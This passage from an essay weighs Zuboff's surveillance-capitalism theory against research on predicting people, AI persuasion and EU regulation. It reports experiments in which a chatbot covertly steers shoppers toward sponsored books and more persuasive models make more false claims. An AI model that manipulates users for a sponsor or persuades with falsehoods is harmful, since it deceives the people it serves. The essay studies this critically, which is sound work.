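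Denham's findings partly support Zuboff's claim to Kavenna that the firm was imitating an ordinary day's work in surveillance capitalism. But if its methods were ordinary, there is no reason to think they were unusually effective. The firm is probably the best example for Cory Doctorow's later charge that Zuboff believes the companies' sales talk. A 2020 experiment by Minali Aggarwal and colleagues, published in 2023 as *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment shows how digital advertising affects voter turnout*, is a better guide to what such a campaign can do. Eight months of online advertising against Donald Trump, costing $8.9 million, had no detectable effect on overall turnout. It appeared to raise turnout by 0.4 percentage points among people leaning towards Joe Biden and lower it by 0.3 points among those leaning towards Trump, although the second figure could easily be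 due to chance.

### How predictable individuals are

A 2017 contest gives the best support for Kavenna's confidence that people are too complex to predict. It used data from the Fragile Families study, which had followed thousands of American children, most of them born to unmarried parents, since around 2000. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, who reported the contest in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020), gave researchers 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, covering birth to age nine. The researchers had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. They could train their models on the real outcomes for half the families, and the organisers scored the predictions on families whose outcomes had been held back. The contest drew valid entries from 160 teams.

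The organisers measured accuracy by comparing each model with someone who knows nothing about a family and always guesses the average:

R² = 1 − (the model's mean squared error ÷ the mean squared error of guessing the average)

A perfect model scores 1, and one that does no better than predicting the average scores 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 means the squared error is a fifth smaller, so the typical error is only about a tenth smaller. A simple model with four variables did nearly as well. The teams used very different techniques, yet their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes.

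Rare events were especially hard. According to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, 6% of families in the training data had been evicted. A model that predicted no evictions would therefore be right 94% of the time without finding a single family in trouble. The entries made large errors for the families who were evicted and small ones for those who weren't. (Beetle would have labelled the evictions Zed.)

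Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, went back to 40 of the families to find out why. They divide a model's expected squared error into irreducible error, which is the variation among people who look identical in the data, and learning error, which is the gap between the model's estimate for such a group and the group's true average. Better algorithms can reduce only learning error. A girl they call Bella was doing well at nine, but then her father died, her mother became depressed and her grades collapsed. A boy they call Charles had a predicted grade average of 3.15 out of 4 but reported 1.75, because for one term he attended online school from the basement, where he played video games. His grades recovered after his mother ordered him back upstairs.

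No amount of data from before age nine could have included those events. This supports Kavenna's conclusion but not quite her reasoning, since Bella's grades fell because of a death in the family, not because she was too complex for mathematics. The contest is also a poor model of a technology company, which doesn't need to forecast six years ahead from old surveys. A company that kept tracking Charles, as the lifechain in *Zed* tracks George Mann, might have noticed the video games within a day. Other sources may also reveal more than survey answers. *Large language models predict cognition and education* reports that predictions from essays by people born in Britain in 1958 nearly matched or beat those from genetic data or expert assessment.

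Language models can now simulate a particular person from what they say about themselves. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interview 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. They gave a language model each person's transcript and survey answers, and asked it to answer other questions as that person would. The participants answered the same questions again two weeks later, which shows how consistent their own answers are. They also played five economic games for real money, such as choosing how much to share with a stranger. The table gives the latest results, from a revision that uses the model Claude Opus 5.5.

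| Source of the prediction | Survey answers correct | Average error in the money games (0 to 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random guessing | 35% | 0.39 |
| The group's commonest answer (survey) or average choice (games) | 59.3% | 0.28 |
| Model given age, gender, politics and similar facts | 60.4% | 0.27 |
| Model given interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.29 |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.21 |

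An earlier version became known for the more striking claim, repeated in *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), that the simulations matched people's answers 85% as accurately as the people matched their own. By that measure, the new figure is 92% (72.8 divided by 79.5), but always guessing the most common answer would score 75%. A fairer measure is the improvement over that guess. The simulations gained 13.5 points out of a possible 20.2, about two thirds of the distance to people's own consistency. That is still a strong result, and it counts against any claim that individuals are simply unpredictable.

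The last column counts against Zuboff, because the companies she describes sell forecasts of what people will do. Giving the model two hours of a person's autobiography improved its predictions of their opinions but not its predictions of their choices about money, where it did about as well as assuming that everyone was average. The model predicted more rational behavior than people showed. It also exaggerated their reactions to influence. In five psychology experiments that the participants took part in, the simulated effects were typically about five times too large. A company that tested its methods of influence on simulated customers would greatly overestimate how well those methods work.

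Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) came closer to predicting behaviour with *Centaur*, a version of the language model Llama 3.1 trained on Psych-101, a collection of more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in psychology experiments. Centaur predicts a participant's next choice from what they have done so far, rather like a lifechain for the laboratory. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) notes that it matches human behaviour better than the original Llama and existing psychological models do, even on some tasks absent from its training. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) disputes that Centaur is a candidate for a unified theory of how people think. This dispute matters little to an advertiser, who needs only accurate predictions. A more important limit is that laboratory tasks offer a few fixed options, whereas George Mann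 had many more, such as swimming in the sea.

Newer systems are much larger. *S²-MAS* (2026) describes a simulated society of 500 million personas, built by statistically calibrating survey data. The simulation may help forecast what populations do, but the number of personas doesn't show how well it would predict any actual person. On current evidence, Kavenna is right about distant events and one-off decisions but too confident about opinions and repetitive choices.

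### Persuasion by AI

Zuboff's theory implies that the more a company knows about someone, the better it can steer them. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested a version of this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). They had 19 language models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues, and measured how far people's agreement moved on a scale from 0 to 100. Some models received personal information, such as the person's starting opinion, their reasons for it, and their age, gender and party. Using this information added 0.43 points to the shift on average, and none of the methods tested added more than 1 point.

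Other changes had larger effects. Telling a model to use facts and evidence in its arguments raised its persuasive effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in post-training, the further training a developer gives a model after it has learned to predict text, were 3.5 points apart. The most persuasive versions made the most factual claims, and more of those claims tended to be false.

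This weakens Zuboff's case for the importance of personal files, with two reservations. The models had a page or so of information about each person, not years of searches and locations. Aggregate data also helped. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which reply would change someone's mind, and letting it choose the replies added 2.3 points to the effect of the open models they tested. A company could learn what works from millions of users and then use it on a stranger. Behavioural data would still be a source of power, as Zuboff argues, but the right to withhold one's own data would protect people less than she hopes.

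*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested behaviour as well as opinion by asking people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the larger of two experiments, talking to an AI for a few minutes raised the signing rate by 19.7 percentage points. The approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, which fits Zuboff's view that power over behaviour need not change belief. But most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported the cause, so it is hard to say that the AI took over their will.

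Effects on opinion also fade. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and professional fundraisers, even after the debaters had practised against it. It lost its advantage when the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. An effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. Lasting influence would probably take repeated conversations. All the participants in these experiments were paid.

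The experiment closest to what Zuboff described to Kavenna tested whether a chatbot could steer shoppers towards sponsored products. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue. They had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. When a search page listed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one, barely more than if they had picked at random. When a chatbot was instructed to promote those books, 61.2% chose one, and fewer than a quarter of those shoppers noticed any bias. Adding a "Sponsored" label and a warning in advance lowered the share who chose a sponsored book only to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

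This steering was done on behalf of a sponsor, went mostly unnoticed, and was far stronger than anything in Facebook's experiments. It supports Zuboff's fear better than any evidence she had in 2019, though it comes from a technology the interview never mentions. But the shoppers had little at stake. They had come without a particular book in mind, and when Salvi and colleagues offered them a dollar instead of the book they had chosen, about two thirds took the dollar.

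## Critics, laws and the two writers' later views, 2019 to 2026

The strongest objections to Zuboff's theory come from critics who dislike the technology companies about as much as she does. They disagree with her about what has gone wrong, and each explanation implies a different law.

### Capitalism, monopoly or surveillance

Evgeny Morozov, who writes on the politics of technology, thinks Zuboff blames a rogue variety of capitalism for the faults of capitalism itself. Morozov (2019), in *Capitalism's New Clothes*, points out that as late as 2009 she was praising Amazon, eBay and Apple for giving people what they wanted on their own terms. He attributes the gloom of her later book to disappointment, because she had expected better from business. He may be right, but her disappointment doesn't show that the theory is wrong.

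His logical objection is more serious. cristobalrn's *Capitalism's new clothes* (2021), a Spanish summary of the review, separates three claims that Morozov finds in the book:

- Google and Facebook collect data in ways that harm their users.
- Surveillance capitalism has become the dominant form of capitalism, and its need for data now overrides older motives.
- Companies behave like surveillance capitalists because surveillance capitalism requires it.

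Morozov argues that Zuboff documents the modest claim about Google and Facebook but only asserts the claim about dominance, and fills the gaps with the circular claim. His own, simpler theory is that companies want long-term profits and collect data when it helps. Uber lost billions of dollars a year while investors kept funding it, and Morozov thinks they did so because they hoped it would beat its rivals, not because they wanted its data.

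The best reply is that the profit motive explains too much. It fits both a company that spies on its customers and one that charges them extra for privacy, so it doesn't help a legislator decide which practice to forbid. Parliaments banned child labour without first agreeing on what was wrong with capitalism. In a review essay for the geography journal Antipode, also titled *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, Whitehead (2019) even calls Zuboff's book a "satisfyingly nimble Marxist analysis" that avoids explaining everything at once. This reply supports her theory as an account of a business practice, but not her claim about its dominance. Morozov also noted that his own theory would still hold if the digital economy moved from targeted advertising to cloud computing or AI, which became a useful test.

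Cory Doctorow, a novelist and digital-rights activist, answered Zuboff in August 2020 with a short book, *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism*. Boing Boing (2020) introduced it with his central claim that the danger is the companies' monopoly power, not an AI-enhanced ability to brainwash people. In a section titled "A monopoly over your friends", Doctorow argues that people stay on Facebook because their friends are there, without anyone having to manipulate them.

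Monopoly is also a problem for Zuboff's theory, in which competition pushes companies from predicting what people do to steering it. A monopolist faces little competition, so it can sell mediocre predictions to advertisers who have nowhere else to go. In August 2024 a US federal court ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, and found that it could raise the price of search advertisements without worrying about rivals.

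Doctorow went further in a talk at Harvard in September 2026 on "enshittification", his word for how platforms decay (Larkin, 2026, *Digital life doesn't have to be this way*). He says a platform attracts users with promises, perhaps to respect their privacy, then betrays them to its business customers, and finally betrays the business customers too. In Zuboff's account, business customers generally get what they pay for.

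Zuboff answers that breaking up the giants might just replace two surveillance capitalists with ten. The Google case gives her some support. In September 2025 the judge declined to break up the company and ordered it to share some of its search data with qualified competitors, including data on how users interact with results. The order may well help competition, but it also sends behavioural data to more companies. In *Cory Doctorow on The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2020) wrote of the two diagnoses, "I think it's both." He seems to be right, since monopoly makes it hard for people to leave and surveillance explains much of what happens to them while they stay.

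Doctorow's other charge, that Zuboff believes the companies' boasts, has held up well for advertising and political campaigns, where measured effects are mostly small. In his 2026 talk, he adds a motive for the boasting. Technology shares trade at high prices because investors expect the companies to take over another industry, and the companies pay many of their best employees partly in shares, so they need people to keep believing their promises. He applies this to AI, which he called "the money-losingest thing the human race has ever done". Jain (2026), in *Cory Doctorow Is Making Peace with AI*, describes him as alert to the circular financing behind AI but unworried about AI as an existential threat, and Farah (2026), in *AI doomerism is misplaced*, presents Doctorow's case that AI's dominance isn't inevitable. But a chatbot can influence people whether or not its maker is solvent, and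 the one that sold sponsored e-books in Salvi and colleagues' experiment steered people very effectively.

### Lucas on theft and certainty

In *The Surveillance Business*, an essay for New Left Review, Lucas criticises the theory's economics. He first objects to describing data collection as theft, because people whose data is copied lose nothing they had before, and their behaviour is still theirs. This is a fair objection to the metaphor, but it is weaker against Zuboff's argument about who decides. A stranger who photographs every page of a diary has wronged its owner even if he returns it the same day.

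The term "surplus" is easier for Lucas to criticize. The same search record can both improve the results and help sell an advertisement, so no data is left over. Zuboff could define the surplus by how a company uses the data, but then, as Lucas notes, it is odd that she also finds a surplus in China's social credit system, which doesn't sell anything.

He also argues that selling certainty would be self-defeating. Suppose a shopper has £50 left this month and five shops each want to sell her something for £50. No platform can guarantee all five a sale. Lucas concludes that a company does better to predict people just well enough to keep several advertisers chasing them, and that money spent on further accuracy is wasted. But the platform could auction the one certain sale, and each shop would bid up to nearly its whole profit on it. Certainty could therefore still be valuable to the company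 selling it, even if only a limited number of customers could buy it.

Zuboff has no comparable answer to his point about advertising. Google and Facebook earned almost all their revenue from advertising, which other companies pay for out of their own earnings. A business that depends on other companies' marketing budgets will struggle to drive the whole economy. Zuboff can reply that the methods are spreading to cars and insurance, but her examples don't show how far they have spread.

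Lucas worries most about the state, which he thinks Zuboff treats as a bystander that sometimes passes bad laws. People can ignore a creepy advertisement, but they can't ignore the police. *Zed* goes further than Zuboff's theory on this point, since its police act on Beetle's forecasts.

### What the new laws restrict

Lucas also wonders how a critic of capitalism was honoured so quickly. In November 2019, a month after the interview appeared, Zuboff received the Axel Springer Award, which had previously gone to Mark Zuckerberg and Jeff Bezos. Ursula von der Leyen, soon to be president of the European Commission, presented it in Berlin. In *They steal our data, they steal our democracy*, Zuboff (2026) recalls von der Leyen's promise that "new technologies will never mean new values". Von der Leyen's Commission later proposed the two laws that come closest to what Zuboff had asked for.

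The Digital Services Act has applied in full since February 2024. It bans online platforms from targeting advertisements through profiling based on sensitive data, such as a person's health, religion, sexuality or political opinions. Platforms also may not use any profiling to target advertisements at users they are reasonably certain are children. They may still target adults based on what they have watched or bought, subject to data-protection law. The Act defines platforms separately from search engines, so these two bans don't obviously cover search advertising, Zuboff's central case.

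Another article bans platforms from designing their pages in ways that deceive or manipulate users. One of its examples is repeatedly asking people to make a choice they have already made. In *Zed*, Bespoke does this to anyone who declines its corrections.

The AI Act's ban on manipulation, in force since February 2025, sounds closer to Zuboff's demand. An AI system breaks it only if all of these hold:

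1. It uses subliminal, "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
2. Their aim or effect is to distort someone's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. The person takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes "significant harm", or is reasonably likely to.

The e-book chatbot would arguably meet the first three conditions but fail the fourth, because buying the wrong novel does not cause significant harm. Under the Act's preamble, common and legitimate commercial practices, including lawful advertising, do not in themselves count as harmful manipulation. Zuboff sees losing the decision as the harm, whereas the Act requires some further injury and so does not prohibit most commercial steering. Older European consumer law does require sellers to disclose paid promotion.

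The Act bans AI systems that build or expand facial recognition databases "through the untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or CCTV footage". This stops a company from collecting millions of faces to make them searchable, but it doesn't give people the general right over their own faces that Zuboff claimed in her interview with Kavenna. A landowner with a camera at the gate falls under ordinary data-protection law instead. The Act also forbids predicting that someone will commit a crime based solely on a profile or their personality. That would rule out many of the arrests in *Zed* if the novel were set in the European Union, but it is set in London.

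The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, kept these bans and added one on AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent. It also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. The duties for credit scoring, one of the first uses of prediction that Zuboff mentioned to Kavenna, will apply from December 2027.

A court has come closer than either law to regulating the prediction itself. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sells lenders scores estimating how likely people are to repay. The court held that calculating a score itself counts as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. Data-protection law allows such decisions only in limited cases, such as with the person's explicit consent. SCHUFA can still sell scores, but it can't always say that the lender alone made the decision.

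| Practice in the interview | What EU law now restricts | What remains legal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicting who will repay a loan | Relying on an automated score, outside limited cases | Selling scores for a lender to weigh with other evidence |
| Judging how safely people drive | Using driving data without a legal basis | Setting premiums from data that drivers agree to share |
| Turning faces into data | Scraping faces to build recognition databases | Face recognition with explicit consent |
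| Steering what people do | Seriously harmful AI manipulation; deceptive platform design | Most nudges and personalised advertising to adults |
| Targeting voters, as Cambridge Analytica did | Using personal data without separate, explicit consent | Political advertisements that don't use personal data |

The last row comes from a regulation on political advertising that took effect in October 2025. Google and Meta, Facebook's parent company, stopped carrying political advertisements in the EU rather than comply.

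American regulators have focused more on prices. In July 2024 the Federal Trade Commission ordered eight companies to explain how they help sellers set prices from personal data. Since November 2025 New York has required sellers that use personal data to set an individual's price by algorithm to display the words "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data", but they can still charge that price. The Commission was stricter with General Motors, which it accused of selling records of people's driving that ended up affecting their insurance. A settlement announced in January 2025 barred the company from giving such data to consumer reporting agencies for five years, but it does not restrict other companies.

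Zuboff wanted to ban the trade in forecasts of what people will do. These measures restrict only certain kinds of data, some methods of influence and a few uses of forecasts, so companies can still buy and sell the forecasts themselves.

### Zuboff's move towards abolition

By December 2025, when El País interviewed her, Zuboff regarded regulation as only a step towards abolishing surveillance capitalism. She was already close to this view in 2019, when she asked for a ban in the interview with Kavenna and wrote in a New Labor Forum article that surveillance capitalism "may even be outlawed". The main change is that she has become less confident that regulators will abolish it by themselves.

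Her account of the damage has changed more. In *Surveillance Capitalism or Democracy?*, Zuboff (2022) describes surveillance capitalism as "what happened when US democracy stood down". The article treats secret, large-scale data extraction as the foundation of the whole system. It also counts Apple among the giants responsible, although Apple had been the closest thing to a source of hope in her 2019 book. Her critic Morozov had mocked that hope, so on this point she moved towards his view.

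In *Zuboff's Dystopia* (Blue Labyrinths, 2026), the critical theorist Shivdeep Grewal reconstructs how the 2022 article links data to the decline of democracy. Extreme misinformation holds people's attention, which earns money. The algorithms spread it because they don't take its content into account. Companies may then come to prefer populist governments, which are less likely to regulate them. Grewal describes this as Huxley's dystopia giving rise to Orwell's.

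That helps explain the July 2026 essay in El País, whose headline calls the companies' leaders "totalitarians-for-profit". Taken literally, the phrase would mean dropping Zuboff's 2019 distinction between instrumentarian power and totalitarianism. On Grewal's reading, the distinction can still hold, because the companies still use indifferent machinery to steer people, and the politicians who benefit carry out the repression later.

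The six steps from data to steering are unchanged, but the political claim is now much stronger. In 2019 she gave surveillance capitalism a large share of the blame for democracy's troubles, whereas the essay's introduction holds a group of corporate power brokers responsible for democratic collapse across the world. The newer claim needs far better evidence, because it has to rule out other causes such as migration, inequality and war. Grewal objects that the theory doesn't explain the rise of populism, since by Zuboff's own account surveillance capitalism flourished under Barack Obama. A delayed effect could answer this objection, but there would have to be evidence of the delay.

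Profile, her British publisher, has listed her next book for March 2027.

### Is AI more of the same?

In the December 2025 interview, Zuboff called AI "surveillance capitalism continuing to evolve and expand". The ways chatbot companies make money only partly fit that description.

Meta fits her description almost exactly. Since December 2025 it has used people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose which advertisements and posts to show them, though not in the EU or Britain. A remark to the assistant about hiking boots becomes behavioural surplus when Meta uses it to sell advertising space.

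OpenAI fits in part. It earns money from subscriptions and from businesses that build on its models, and in February 2026 it began testing advertisements on ChatGPT's free and cheapest versions in the United States. The company promised that advertisements would not affect the answers and that it would not sell users' data to advertisers. Google had also promised not to sell users' data, but a company can keep that promise and still sell predictions. The promise about answers matters more, because an advertisement beside an answer resembles search advertising, whereas the chatbot in the e-book experiment made its sales pitch in the answer itself.

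Anthropic fits Zuboff's account of surveillance capitalism least well. Most of its revenue comes from businesses, and in February 2026 it said that its chatbot, Claude, would stay free of advertisements. Like OpenAI, it may use consumers' chats to train its models unless they opt out. Under Zuboff's definition, those chats aren't clearly "behavioral surplus", because they are used to improve the service, as Google used its users' data before 2001.

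Her argument about legitimacy applies more easily to all three companies. AI developers trained their models on enormous amounts of writing without asking most of the people who wrote it, which looks much like taking human experience as free raw material. But subscribers buy an essay or a working program rather than a forecast of another person's behaviour.

Parts of AI are surveillance capitalism and more could become so, but AI as a whole isn't. Google turned to behavioural data when investors wanted revenue, and AI companies with large losses face the same temptation. Morozov's theory also allowed for this shift in 2019. Companies that want profit will sell subscriptions where people pay for them and advertisements where they don't, and the choice can be explained without any special need for behavioural data.

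### Kavenna and games without rules

Kavenna has kept writing about what systems can't capture. She joined a discussion of AI on BBC Radio 4's *Start the Week*, and in 2026 she published the novel *Seven; Or, How to Play a Game Without Rules*. Its narrator works for a philosopher who studies "boxes", the categories people sort the world into. The narrator gets drawn into the lore of an ancient board game called Seven.

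The subtitle refers to a problem that *Zed* had left open. Computers became unbeatable at chess, where the rules define in advance what counts as a move and as a win, but anyone forecasting human behavior has to guess at both. When George Mann did something that Beetle hadn't listed, the company put it in the category it called Zed.
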